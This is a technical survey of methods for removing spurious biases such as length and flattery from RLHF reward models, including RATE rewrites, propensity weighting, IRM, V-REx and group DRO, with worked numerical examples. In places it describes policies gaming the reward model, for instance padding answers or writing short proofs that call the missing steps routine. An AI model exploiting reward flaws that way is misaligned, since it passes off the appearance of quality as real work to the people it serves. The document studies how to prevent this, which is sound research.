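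### Combinations that don't occur

Gui and Veitch solve a problem that comes from holding too much fixed, but their method doesn't help when the responses needed for a comparison can't exist. If a complete proof of a difficult theorem needs 500 words, no 50-word answer can contain it. The effect of cutting that proof to 50 words while keeping its content is therefore undefined.

The formula's weight for an untreated text is proportional to g/(1 − g), which is 1 when g is 0.5 and 99 when g is 0.99. The weight grows without limit as g approaches 1, so the estimate comes to depend on a handful of unusual responses. A developer can restrict the analysis to content that fits both lengths, such as the answer to a factual question with or without filler, but the result then applies only to that kind of content.

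Gui and Veitch point out that the propensity shows when identification fails, provided the network estimates Q₀ and Q₁ well. That condition is hard to meet for the proofs, because Q₀ would be the expected verdict on a complete 50-word proof, and an estimate of it cannot be checked against any data. If the network happens to predict the same verdicts for a long proof and a good short answer to another question, the two will look comparable and the propensity will not show that identification has failed.

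Other gaps exist only because nobody collected the data, so more annotation could fill them, though it could not produce the 50-word proof. For instance, HH-RLHF has no data on how the annotators who judged harmlessness would have judged the helpfulness prompts, but a developer could ask some of them to do so.

Both kinds of gap matter more for reward models than for most statistical work, because a policy in training can generate responses unlike any in the dataset. It might learn to write 50-word answers that state a theorem and describe the remaining steps as routine. The reward for such an answer depends on how the reward model extrapolates.

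Even if every combination occurs, some may be rare. Suppose the reward depends linearly on completeness and length, which have a correlation of ρ across pairs. In ordinary regression, the variance of the estimated weight on length is then 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. If each feature records only which answer has more of it, and the more complete answer is also the longer one in 95% of pairs, ρ is 0.9 and the developer needs about 5.3 times as many comparisons for the same precision. Collecting enough counterexamples to lower that share to 80% reduces the factor to 1.6. If the correlation is 1, as Liu and colleagues assumed in their proof, no number of comparisons is enough to estimate the weight on length.

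### Rewriting the rewrite

A developer who wants to know what a reward model rewards, rather than what annotators reward, can fill some of the gaps in the data by writing the missing responses and scoring them with the model. Reber and colleagues' method, RATE, uses a language model to write these responses. For example, the prompt might tell the language model to make a response negative in sentiment and change nothing else.

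Language models asked to change one attribute of a response tend to change others too. GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos when it rewrites text to change the sentiment, whether it is making the sentiment more positive or more negative. Suppose a reward model adds 0.4 for length and 0.3 for the absence of typos, and all the original responses contain typos. A long original scores 0.4 and its short rewrite, which has no typos, scores 0.3, so the apparent effect of length is only 0.1. A short original scores 0 and its long rewrite scores 0.7, so the apparent effect is 0.7.

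RATE rewrites the short rewrite again to make it long. The second rewrite scores 0.7 and the first scores 0.3, so the difference is 0.4, the correct answer. For short originals, RATE compares the long rewrite with a short rewrite of it, which also gives 0.4. The calculation doesn't use the original's reward, and the language model has rewritten both texts that RATE compares.

In this example, a single rewrite would get the overall average right if half of the originals were long, because the two errors of 0.3 have opposite signs and would cancel. If 80% were long, the estimate would be 0.22. In both cases, the estimated effects on the treated and the untreated would be wrong.

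Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives unbiased estimates of all three effects under two main assumptions, provided the reward is bounded.

The first assumption is that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This holds if the language model corrects typos in both directions, but it may fail when the model rewrites for length. If the model adds factual errors whenever it lengthens a response and removes them when it shortens one, only the long versions contain errors. If those errors lower the reward by 0.2, RATE would estimate the effect of length as 0.2 instead of 0.4, however many responses the developer tested.

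The other assumption is that the unwanted changes add to the reward separately, without interacting with the attribute or the rest of the response. This fails if typos lower the reward more in a short answer than in a long one. RATE would then measure the effect of length in text without typos, which differs from its effect in the original responses. Reber and colleagues present these assumptions only as sufficient conditions, to show that imperfect rewrites can give a valid estimate.

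A simple check for unwanted changes is to reverse a rewrite and see whether the rewards return to where they started. In the RATE study, a language model changed the sentiment of HH-RLHF responses and then changed it back, and ArmoRM, an open reward model, scored the original and restored responses. The distribution of rewards had shifted, so the rewriting had changed something besides sentiment. RATE recovered the correct effects in the study's experiments, whereas estimates from single rewrites or raw comparisons picked up spurious associations. The estimates also differed substantially for leading reward models on common benchmarks.

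### Attributes measured with error

Flattery is harder to measure exactly than length. PRISM, for instance, relies on GPT-4o to rate it. Because such ratings contain errors, a reward can be uncorrelated with rated flattery and still favor actual flattery.

Suppose the reward is quality + 0.41 · F, where F is the true amount of flattery, with a variance of 1 and no relation to quality. The rating is M = F + error. Its reliability, meaning the share of its variance that comes from F, is 0.7, so M has a variance of 1/0.7 = 1.43, of which 0.43 comes from the error. The developer regresses the reward on the rating and subtracts the fitted effect. Because of the error, the fitted slope is not 0.41 but 0.7 · 0.41 = 0.29. Subtracting 0.29 · M leaves

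quality + 0.12 · F − 0.29 · error.

This corrected reward is uncorrelated with the rating, because F contributes a covariance of 0.12 and the error contributes −0.29 · 0.43, or −0.12. The reward therefore passes the developer's check, but 30% of the true effect of flattery remains, and responses now lose reward when GPT-4o overrates their flattery. At a β of 0.1, reinforcement learning still multiplies a response's odds by about 3.4 for each extra unit of F.

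A developer who knew the reliability was 0.7 could divide the slope by 0.7 and subtract the full 0.41 · M. This would remove the effect of F and leave only the effect of the error. But the reward would then correlate negatively with the ratings, so the better correction would look like a mistake under the usual check. To estimate reliability, the developer can correlate two ratings whose errors are independent. The errors in two GPT-4o ratings probably aren't independent, since the model is likely to repeat many of its mistakes, and the estimate would then be too high.

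A penalty during training can do better than this subtraction, depending on where the errors come from. The reward model's only input is the text, so it can't predict random errors. If the errors are random, the only way to remove the reward's correlation with the ratings is to remove the whole linear effect of F. If the errors follow from the text, as when GPT-4o rates ordinary politeness as flattery, the reward model can learn them too. The uncorrelated reward closest to the original in squared error is then the flawed reward above, which keeps 30% of the effect. An MMD penalty wouldn't necessarily rule out this reward, because zero correlation already means independence when the variables are jointly normal.

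Errors in measuring a confounder also leave bias in the estimate. In the example of experts and laypeople, suppose the developer has no record of expertise and guesses it from the prompt, with 80% accuracy for both groups. Comparing long and short answers among users with the same *guessed* expertise reduces the spurious difference from 18 points to 13, removing only about a quarter of the bias.

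*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) simulates a similar case for reward models. A hidden variable, user engagement, raises both the quality of a response's content and its length. People's preference depends only on content quality, with a weight of 2, but the reward model receives the exact length and only a noisy measure of content quality. Ordinary regression then gives length a weight of about 0.53, although its true effect is zero.

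Fokoué attributes this to the common cause, but it also requires noise in the measure of content. With an exact measure, the regression would give length a weight of zero, however strongly engagement linked length and content. With a noisy measure, length gets a nonzero weight because it carries information about content that the measure misses.

Fokoué's remedy is double machine learning, which predicts both the outcome and the treatment from the confounders and then relates the two sets of residuals. In another of the simulations, where the true effect is 0.5 and the confounder is measured without error, ordinary regression has a bias of about 0.31 at every sample size, and double machine learning has a bias below 0.002.

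For the reward model, Fokoué removes from both the content measure and the preference whatever length can predict, and reports that the resulting reward gives length a weight of about zero. Length has no weight because the final reward leaves it out, so the procedure would give the same zero even if people did prefer longer answers. It can enforce a designer's decision about length but can't test whether length matters. If the relationships are linear, the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem implies that content gets the same weight as in the ordinary regression, and that weight is still below 2 because of the noise.

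Fokoué also recommends using an instrumental variable, which affects preference only through the quality of the response. The example given is assigning response templates at random, so that format varies independently of content. These templates would do the opposite of what an instrument must do, because they would change format and leave quality alone. They would, however, be a good way to measure how format affects annotators.

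### Clicks, copies and upvotes

A company with millions of users can collect far more clicks, copies and upvotes than paid comparisons. Search engines have long used such data, but users click on a result partly because of its position in the ranking. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) addresses this bias by weighting each click by the inverse of its propensity, the probability that the user noticed the result. If users notice the top result every time and the tenth result one time in five, a click on the tenth should count five times as much. The method needs only a small experiment with randomized rankings to estimate these probabilities, and can then learn from ordinary logs.

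*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to reward models to deal with two faults in user feedback. People tend to leave feedback on responses they feel strongly about, and some of the feedback is wrong. (Yang and colleagues' method has the same name but works differently.)

For the selection problem, they weight each training example by the inverse of its propensity, the probability that a user gives feedback on the response. In the earlier example, users liked 50 long answers and 50 short ones but copied only 15 of the long and 10 of the short, so the propensities were 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing the copies by the propensities gives 15/0.3 = 50 and 10/0.2 = 50, which removes the apparent preference for length. This again requires overlap. If users never copy anything from a casual chat, there are no copies to reweight, and if they copy 1% of the time, each copy counts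 as 100.

For wrong feedback, the method replaces the ordinary loss with one that models how the errors arise. A standard correction of this type shows the principle. Suppose 20% of all verdicts are recorded the wrong way round, and let ℓ(like) and ℓ(dislike) be the losses for each verdict. For a recorded like, the corrected loss is

[0.8 · ℓ(like) − 0.2 · ℓ(dislike)] / 0.6,

and for a recorded dislike the two losses change places. Averaged over the errors, this equals the loss on the true verdict. Without the correction, a response that 90% of users like would appear to have 74% approval. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose unbiased losses for noisy preference data, both for reward models and for direct preference optimization.

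A correction with a single error rate doesn't help if the errors depend on length. Suppose users like half of the long answers and half of the short ones, but a fifth of the long answers they dislike are recorded as liked. Recorded approval is then 60% for long answers and 50% for short ones. To correct this, the developer needs a separate error rate for long answers. Estimating it requires finding out what users really thought of those answers, which already measures the length bias by other means.

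The reported gains on two safety benchmarks are large, at 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench. They are evidence that the corrections produce better rewards for safety, but they don't measure how much of a length bias the method would remove.

Propensities are also harder to estimate for copies than for search results. A copy requires that the user liked the answer and acted on it, so the copy rate measures only the product of the two probabilities. If users copy 15% of long answers, they may like 50% and copy 30% of those, or like 30% and copy 50% of those.

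ImplicitRM, the method from Wang and colleagues' study of copied answers, tries to estimate both, using one network to predict whether the user likes an answer and another to predict whether the user would copy an answer they liked. Each uncopied answer then counts as partly liked. If a long answer has a 50% chance of being liked and a 30% chance of being copied if liked, the probability that the user liked it, given that they didn't copy it, is 0.5 · 0.7/0.85, or 41%. Over 100 such answers, the 15 copied ones and 41% of the other 85 add up to 50, the correct number of liked answers. Training alternates between computing these probabilities and updating the two networks.

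The method's guarantee of unbiasedness assumes that these shares are already correct. The objective doesn't ensure this, because it treats the two networks identically. The probability of a copy depends only on the product of their predictions, so swapping the predictions doesn't change it. We therefore can't tell from copies alone which network has learned preference and which has learned the habit of copying.

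It still did well in simulations. The table gives the share of variance in true preferences that each method explained on three datasets.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied answer as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Add propensity weights | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best competing method on each dataset | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

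Simple propensity weighting barely helped, and made results worse on HelpSteer, because it still treated uncopied answers as disliked. Existing methods, many of which allow for liked answers among the uncopied ones, also achieved most of the improvement over the first row. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing either half of ImplicitRM's correction lowered its score, to 0.68 in one case and 0.65 in the other, though the paper's text and table differ on which score belongs to which half. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the first method shrank as users acted more often, from about 0.65 when they acted on 10% of the answers they liked to 0.10 when they acted on 90%.

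*WildReward*, by Peng, Qi and colleagues, extracts 186,000 instances of user feedback from WildChat, a collection of real chats between people and language models. It trains a reward model to predict this feedback directly, without pairs of responses. This avoids guessing how simulated users would behave, but nobody knows the true preferences of the people in the chats, especially those who left without commenting. A company that runs its own chat product could ask a random sample of users, including those who hadn't copied the last answer, whether they liked it. If most of them replied, even a small sample would show whether users like 50% of the long answers or 30%.

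## Invariance across datasets and data sources

Most of the corrections so far require measuring each spurious variable. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, needs only a record of where each comparison came from. It treats each source of data as an environment and looks for features that predict the label in the same way in every environment. Suppose the longer response wins 80% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another, while the more accurate response wins 70% of the time in both. IRM would keep accuracy and drop length, without anyone having to identify length as spurious beforehand.

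Like Crome's causal graph, IRM assumes that real causes of people's choices have the same effect in every dataset, while spurious correlations may change.

### From two levels to one derivative

IRM divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns text into features, and a predictor w, which turns those features into a prediction. Write R_e for the average loss in environment e. IRM solves

minimize Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, where w must also be the best predictor on Φ in every environment.

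If Φ includes length, the best predictor gives the longer response an 80% chance in one dataset and 55% in the other, so no single w is best in both. If Φ includes only accuracy, a w that gives the more accurate response a 70% chance is best in both. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that for the logistic loss, the constraint is equivalent to requiring that examples with the same features have the same average label in every environment.

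The problem has two levels, because checking the constraint means solving another optimization problem in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a simpler version, IRMv1. The network outputs the prediction directly, and w shrinks to a single number that multiplies the output and always equals 1. IRMv1 then penalizes the network if a slightly different w would lower the loss in any environment:

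Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ · (derivative of R_e(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²].

This carries over easily to reward models because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, training a reward model is logistic regression on reward differences. The output that w multiplies is the margin. The loss on one pair becomes −log σ(w · margin), and its derivative with respect to w is −(1 − σ(w · margin)) · margin. Setting w to 1, averaging over the source and squaring gives the penalty for that source:

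(average of (1 − σ(margin)) · margin)².

A pair that the model ranks correctly with a margin of 2 contributes 0.12 · 2 = 0.24 to the average. A pair that it misranks by 2 contributes −0.88 · 2 = −1.76. These contributions cancel on average if the model gets 88% of such pairs right, which is the accuracy that a margin of 2 predicts. The penalty is therefore zero when the reward model is, on average, neither overconfident nor underconfident in that source. It depends only on margins, so it has the advantage over kernel penalties that compare rewards across prompts of being unaffected by the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards.

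V-REx, a later method from David Krueger and colleagues, compares the losses themselves. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, write it as

average of R_e + λ · variance of R_e across environments.

A model that relies on length would have a lower loss where length predicts the winner well, so the variance would be positive. (Group DRO also compares losses across groups, but it minimizes the highest one and doesn't try to make them equal.)

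### Careful and hurried annotators

Both penalties assume that a correct reward model would fit every source equally well. This fails if some annotators make more mistakes than others.

Suppose the annotators in two sources want the same thing from a response. Those in one source are careful and choose the better response 75% of the time, while those in the other are hurried and choose it 60% of the time. Suppose also that a reward model ranks every pair correctly with the same margin m. Its loss on the careful source is lowest at m = ln 3, or 1.10, where the loss is 0.56. Its loss on the hurried source is lowest at m = ln 1.5, or 0.41, where the loss is 0.67. With equal amounts of data from each source, ordinary training gives a margin of 0.73.

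If a share p of annotators choose the better response, the IRMv1 penalty for their source is m²(p − σ(m))². It is zero when m = 0 or σ(m) = p. The second condition can't hold for both sources, so the penalty is zero in both only when m = 0. The losses in the two sources differ by 0.15 · m, so V-REx's variance penalty is also zero only when m = 0. Both penalties therefore push the reward model towards giving every response the same score, even though its ranking is already perfect.

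| Penalty strength λ | Margin with IRMv1 | Margin with V-REx |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

If every margin shrank by the same factor, a developer could compensate with a smaller β in reinforcement learning. The problem is more serious when the reward model has another feature to use. Suppose length is unrelated to quality, and both groups of annotators favor long answers enough that the longer response wins 60% of the time in each source. The table gives the chance that the better response wins.

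| Pair | Careful annotators | Hurried annotators |
|---|---|---|
| The better response is longer | 85% | 70% |
| The better response is shorter | 65% | 50% |

The better response still wins 75% of the time overall in one source and 60% in the other. Length now predicts the winner equally well in both sources, but quality does not. If the reward can depend only on quality and length, then as λ grows, IRMv1 and V-REx both approach a reward that gives the longer response a margin of 0.41 and ignores quality, which is what the designer wanted to reward. The exact form of IRM gives the same length-biased reward.

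A test of stability already misses any bias that all annotators share, and unequal noise also makes real quality look unstable.

Kamath and colleagues point out that an invariant predictor's loss can vary between environments, for instance when regression labels are noisier in some environments than in others. IRM allows this variation, but V-REx penalizes it. If people rate responses on a numerical scale and their errors average zero, hurried raters give the same average rating as careful ones, so IRM's condition still holds. When people compare responses instead, random mistakes pull the chance of choosing the better response towards 50%, which changes the quantity that IRM requires to be constant.

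### A separate scale for each source

An obvious fix is to give each source its own scale s_e, so that the probability of choosing the better response is σ(s_e · margin). If every pair has a margin of 1, scales of 1.10 and 0.41 fit the careful and hurried annotators exactly, respectively.

Others have proposed similar changes to the Bradley–Terry model for different reasons. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests adding a learned variance term. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies reward models that predict both an average reward and a standard deviation for each response, using four datasets in which several people judged each comparison. A standard deviation for each response can represent disagreement about that response, but a scale for each source comes closer to modeling differences in how carefully the sources were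 labeled.

Fitting a separate reward scale for each data source makes the IRMv1 penalty ineffective. The penalty measures only whether rescaling the rewards would lower the loss, and once each source has its best scale, rescaling cannot lower it further. The penalty is therefore zero for *any* reward, including one that counts words.

V-REx has the opposite problem. It penalizes even the correct reward, because the two sources' losses still differ (0.56 and 0.67) with the best scales. A developer could subtract from each source's loss the lowest value that its noise allows, but would first have to estimate the noise. Having two people judge the same pairs would help with this. If their mistakes are independent, two careful annotators agree 62.5% of the time and two hurried ones 52%. If both annotators favored length, they would agree more often, and the developer would underestimate the noise.

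A more useful test would compare the relative weights of different features. In the example with length, the careful annotators' choices imply weights of 1.18 on quality and 0.56 on length, while the hurried annotators' imply 0.42 on each. Rescaling can't turn one set of weights into the other, so the two sources weight length differently relative to quality. The test doesn't identify which feature to drop, and it requires a measure of quality, which IRM was supposed to make unnecessary.

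### How many sources are enough

Even when annotators are equally careful, a few sources may not be enough to expose every spurious feature. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyse a model with invariant features, which have the same relationship to the label in every environment, and environmental features, whose relationship to the label changes between environments. When the model is linear and some mild conditions hold, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if and only if there are more environments than environmental features.

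IRM can fail to remove spurious features when there are too few datasets. Suppose chosen responses in one dataset exceed rejected ones by an average of 0.4 units of length and 0.1 units of flattery. In a second dataset the differences are 0.2 and 0.3, and the two features are independent and have the same spread in both datasets. Each feature is unstable on its own, but the sum of the two is 0.5 higher in chosen responses in both datasets. A reward for length plus flattery therefore passes IRM's test, and because it also lowers the training loss, IRM will use it. Adding a third dataset with differences of 0.3 and 0.1 would make this reward fail the test, since the sum there is only 0.4 higher. With ten spurious features, a developer would need eleven datasets whose biases differ enough that no combination of the features is stable across all of them.

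Kamath and colleagues have a more optimistic result. If there are finitely many possible inputs and the environments vary smoothly with some parameter (in a strict mathematical sense), two environments are almost always enough for exact IRM to identify everything that is invariant across the whole family. This is consistent with the linear result because length and flattery vary continuously in that example, so its possible inputs are not finite. The result doesn't extend to IRMv1, because their proof for the condition that IRMv1 relaxes needs infinitely many environments even when the inputs are finite.

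They also give a simple case in which IRMv1 fails no matter how many environments of a certain kind it has. The task is to predict a label from two bits representing the shape and color of a handwritten digit. Shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. Color matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and only 10% at test time. The table gives the squared-error losses.

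| Predictor | Training environments | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Shape only (exact IRM) | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always guess zero | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on color more than ordinary training does, and the reliance grows with λ. This happens because the penalty averages errors within each environment. The predictor is overconfident when shape and color agree and underconfident when they disagree, and the two errors cancel in both environments. Adding environments where color matches the label more than 72% of the time doesn't change the result. Kamath and colleagues found a similar failure with the logistic loss, which reward models use. When they trained neural networks on images of colored digits, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training in this case, so the failure was milder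 than the theory predicts.

Random variation between samples makes strict invariance even harder to achieve. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, shape matches the label 75% of the time in all three environments, and the condition behind IRMv1 leads to a good predictor. They then changed the numbers slightly, as random sampling might, so that shape matched 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9% of the time, with similar small changes for color. The only predictor that still met the condition exactly was one that always outputs zero. The careful and hurried annotators posed the same problem, but with a gap of fifteen percentage points instead of one. A moderate λ avoids this result, but then the penalty no longer enforces invariance, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose λ.

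Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a more worrying result for nonlinear models by constructing a predictor that ignores the environmental features on nearly all the training data and relies on them everywhere else. Its IRMv1 penalty is tiny because very little training data falls in the regions where it uses those features. In a new environment far enough from the training environments, it makes almost the same predictions as a model trained the ordinary way. If the spurious correlations reverse there, it is wrong almost every time. The same argument applies to V-REx and related penalties.

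The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but training might not produce it. Reward models are still unusually exposed to the risk, because a policy moves away from the responses in the comparisons as it trains. For example, a reward model might ignore length in ordinary answers but reward it in answers twice as long as any in its training data. That model would pass the test on every source, and reinforcement learning could still push the policy toward those longer answers.

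### Evidence from text classification

There seem to be no published tests of IRMv1 or V-REx on a reward model trained from comparisons of language-model responses, so the evidence comes from related problems. In recommender systems, *User Invariant Preference Learning for Multi-Behavior Recommendation* (2025) uses IRM to find preferences that hold across different kinds of user behavior. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) is closer to language-model training. It adds an MMD penalty to the direct preference optimization loss so that the policy's probabilities have similar distributions in every environment. This penalty is more like the kernel penalties than IRM because it compares the outputs themselves rather than how well they fit the labels.

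In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that IRMv1 can remove a shortcut from text. They trained classifiers to predict whether a book review was helpful, what a news article was about, and whether a film was a thriller or a romance. For each task they created shortcuts in three ways: the label determined a feature of the text, a hidden common cause affected both, or examples were selected so that the two were correlated. Each shortcut was stronger in one training environment than in the other, and its correlation with the label was reversed at test time.

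IRMv1 beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. In one case, a token inserted into book reviews matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. When the token always pointed to the wrong label, ordinary training scored 11.7% and IRMv1 scored 67.2%. On data like the training set, IRMv1 was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate because it did not use a cue that still worked there. Even a small difference between the training environments helped, and larger differences generally helped more.

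These conditions suit IRMv1 well. Each dataset had one designed shortcut and two environments, roughly as the linear theory requires. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model, which left little room for the nonlinear failure. IRMv1 still performed well when they added label noise, but they used the same noise rate in both environments. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about careful and hurried annotators, whose error rates would differ.

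Grunenwald and colleagues describe a 2021 study of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Treating genres of text as environments brought little benefit, but environments built to differ in a known bias worked better. Preference datasets from different companies are more like genres, because they differ in many ways at once and nobody has arranged for only the length bias to vary. A developer who can build environments that differ in length bias must already have identified length as the problem, and could then use a penalty that targets it directly.

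A shortcut that carries some real meaning is also harder to remove without losing accuracy. In another experiment, the researchers inserted actors' names into film reviews, linking one actor to positive reviews and another to negative ones. A strong IRMv1 penalty reduced the accuracy gap between reviews with helpful and misleading names from 29.6 points to 5.5, but overall accuracy under the changed conditions fell from 73.9% to 70.4%. A weaker penalty raised overall accuracy to 74.5% but left the model more reliant on the names. Length probably behaves more like the actors' names than like a meaningless token.

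### Rewards learned from demonstrations

IRMv1 has been useful for inferring rewards from examples of experts performing a task. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) treats each expert as an environment and assumes that all the experts pursue the same goal, which their personal preferences only perturb. Using this method on annotators would mean assuming that any disagreement should be removed, which is a lot to assume when people want different things.

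One experiment used a grid with a goal in the far corner and three groups of experts who took different paths to it. One path was much more common in the data than the others. The learned reward overfitted to the demonstrations without the penalty but accounted for all three paths with it, and a stronger penalty improved the reward further.

They then learned rewards for simulated robots, changed the physics, and trained new policies on those rewards. When they varied the robots' body mass, the penalty improved performance for three of the five robots and did no harm for the other two. They reported results at the best penalty strengths for each robot, which makes the results look better than a developer could expect without knowing the true reward. The robot demonstrations also differed only because the researchers added random noise to the actions of trained policies, which is quite different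 from using experts with different preferences.

An earlier paper by two of the same researchers had more mixed results. In *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023) applied IRMv1 to a discriminator, a network that learns to tell an expert's actions from a policy's and whose output serves as the reward. In a simple navigation task, the version with the IRMv1 penalty did better than the one without it in only 16 of the 32 comparisons in their table, although they describe a consistent benefit. The gains on simulated robots were clearer. With one of the imitation methods, the average score for a four-legged robot called Ant rose from 2,163 to 4,291, but scores varied a lot between runs.

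### Equal performance as a goal for the policy

Developers can also apply the variance penalty to the policy. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen et al., 2023) does this without any record of where the data came from. A classifier sorts responses into two groups to maximize the difference in their average return (the total reward for a response). The policy then maximizes its return minus a penalty on that difference, and the two steps alternate throughout training. The method also varies the KL penalty, keeping the policy closer to its starting point on responses that the classifier places in the better-performing group.

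With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting policy did better than ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. On prompts that tested harmlessness, it won 40.4% of comparisons and lost 25.9%, with the rest tied. On helpfulness, it won 29.5% and lost 6.7%, and human judges gave similar results. Without the variance penalty, it won 31.1% and lost 30.1% on harmlessness, so most of the harmlessness gain came from that penalty rather than the adjustable KL term.

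This is good evidence for the training method but weak evidence for causal invariance. The classifier separated easy data, where reward rose quickly, from hard data, where it rose slowly, and nothing ensures that these groups differ in the strength of a spurious correlation. Returns also include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so the classifier may partly have sorted prompts by that constant. The reward model itself did not change, so if it overrated length equally in both groups, the policy could satisfy the penalty and still learn to pad its responses. The method may have helped because rapid gains in reward often come from exploiting the reward model, and holding back the easy group limits that exploitation.

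Wang, Yao and colleagues found a case where the variance penalty does serious damage. They wanted a language model to behave the same way however a user phrases a request. For each request, they wrote some versions with answers that a program could check, such as multiple-choice questions, and some open-ended versions with answers that a language model had to judge. The checkable versions had more reliable rewards and were usually easier.

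With two contexts, V-REx's penalty is λ(R₁ − R₂)²/4. Adding it to the average loss changes the weight on the easier context's loss R₁ from ½ to

½ · [1 − λ(R₂ − R₁)].

If λ times the gap exceeds 1, the weight is negative, and training worsens the model's fit to the easier context to close the gap. Ordinary training leaves a gap of 0.11 between the careful and hurried annotators, so any λ above about 9 would at first worsen the reward model's fit to the careful annotators.

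The experiments matched this prediction. The table gives the share of requests for which the model handled every version correctly, on test data similar to the training data.

| Training | Safety | Moral reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 71.2% | 34.3% | 64.6% |
| With V-REx | 35.4% | 7.2% | 60.7% |
| With Anchor Invariance Regularization | 84.6% | 59.9% | 63.7% |

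V-REx did little harm in mathematics, where a program could check most versions and the rewards were about equally reliable, but it did a lot of harm in the other two areas.

Anchor Invariance Regularization uses a one-sided penalty. It treats the current loss on the checkable versions as a fixed target and penalizes the squared difference between that target and the loss on the open-ended versions. Training can close the gap only by changing performance on the open-ended versions. On safety requests from a different generation process, the method raised the share that the model handled correctly in every version from 13.7% to 60.8%, while V-REx lowered it to 8.8%.

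The one-sided penalty works because the same request should be equally manageable in either format. Preference data from different sources need not meet that condition. If a developer used the careful annotators as the anchor, the hurried annotators' loss could never fall from 0.67 to 0.56, however good the reward model became. The penalty would stay active, and its only effect would be to give the hurried source more weight. The margin would move from 0.73 towards 0.41, which at least avoids the collapse to zero. But if both groups also like long answers, as in the earlier table, the weight on length would rise from about 60% of the weight on quality to 100%, because the hurried annotators weigh the two equally.

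## Training for the worst-off group

A penalty on differences between groups' losses can fall because the better-served group gets worse, which is what happened with V-REx. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes only the highest group loss, so making another group worse never helps:

minimize over r the maximum over groups g of L_g(r),

where L_g is the average Bradley–Terry loss on group g's comparisons. Ordinary training minimizes the average over all comparisons, so a group counts in proportion to its size. As *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) points out, a low average loss doesn't mean that a model does well on every group, especially the small ones, even if the proportions never change.

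### Raising the weight of the worst group

The usual algorithm comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). It gives each group a weight, and the weights add up to 1. At every step, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by exp(η · L_g), where η is a step size and L_g is the group's loss, and rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. It then updates the model on the weighted sum of the losses.

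Suppose again that every pair contains a long and a short version of the same content, and annotators choose the long one 60% of the time. The first group is the pairs that the long version won, and the second is the pairs that the short version won. Ordinary training has given the long version a bonus of 0.41, so the loss is 0.51 in the first group and 0.92 in the second. The table shows two steps of group DRO from there, with equal starting weights and both step sizes set to 1.

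| | Weight where longer won | Weight where shorter won | Length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| After one step | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| After two steps | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

In the first step, the weights grow by factors of exp(0.51) = 1.67 and exp(0.92) = 2.5, which rescale to 0.4 and 0.6. The slope of the weighted loss with respect to the bonus is σ(bonus) minus the weight on the pairs that the longer response won, or 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the bonus falls by 0.2. The second step works the same way with losses of 0.60 and 0.80. At a bonus of zero, both losses are 0.69, which is the lowest possible worst-group loss. More steps this large would overshoot zero, because the weights still favor the pairs that the shorter response won. Real training uses much smaller steps.

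*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as a game between one player who chooses the model and another who chooses the group weights. If the losses are bounded and convex in the model's parameters, reaching a worst-group loss within ε of the best possible takes a number of samples proportional to m log(m)/ε² for m groups. Going from 10 groups to 100 at the same ε takes about 20 times as much data. The convexity condition holds for a reward that is linear in fixed features, but not for a neural network trained in full.

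### Groups for shortcuts and groups of people

Developers use group DRO for two purposes, which need different groups. To discourage a shortcut, they make one group for each combination of label and spurious variable, as in the example. To protect a minority, they group the data by the people or sources it came from.

In one of Sagawa and colleagues' tasks, a model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences often used words such as "never" in contradictions, so a model could learn to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. Crossing the three labels with the presence or absence of negation gives six groups, and a model that relies on negation does badly on contradictions without it.

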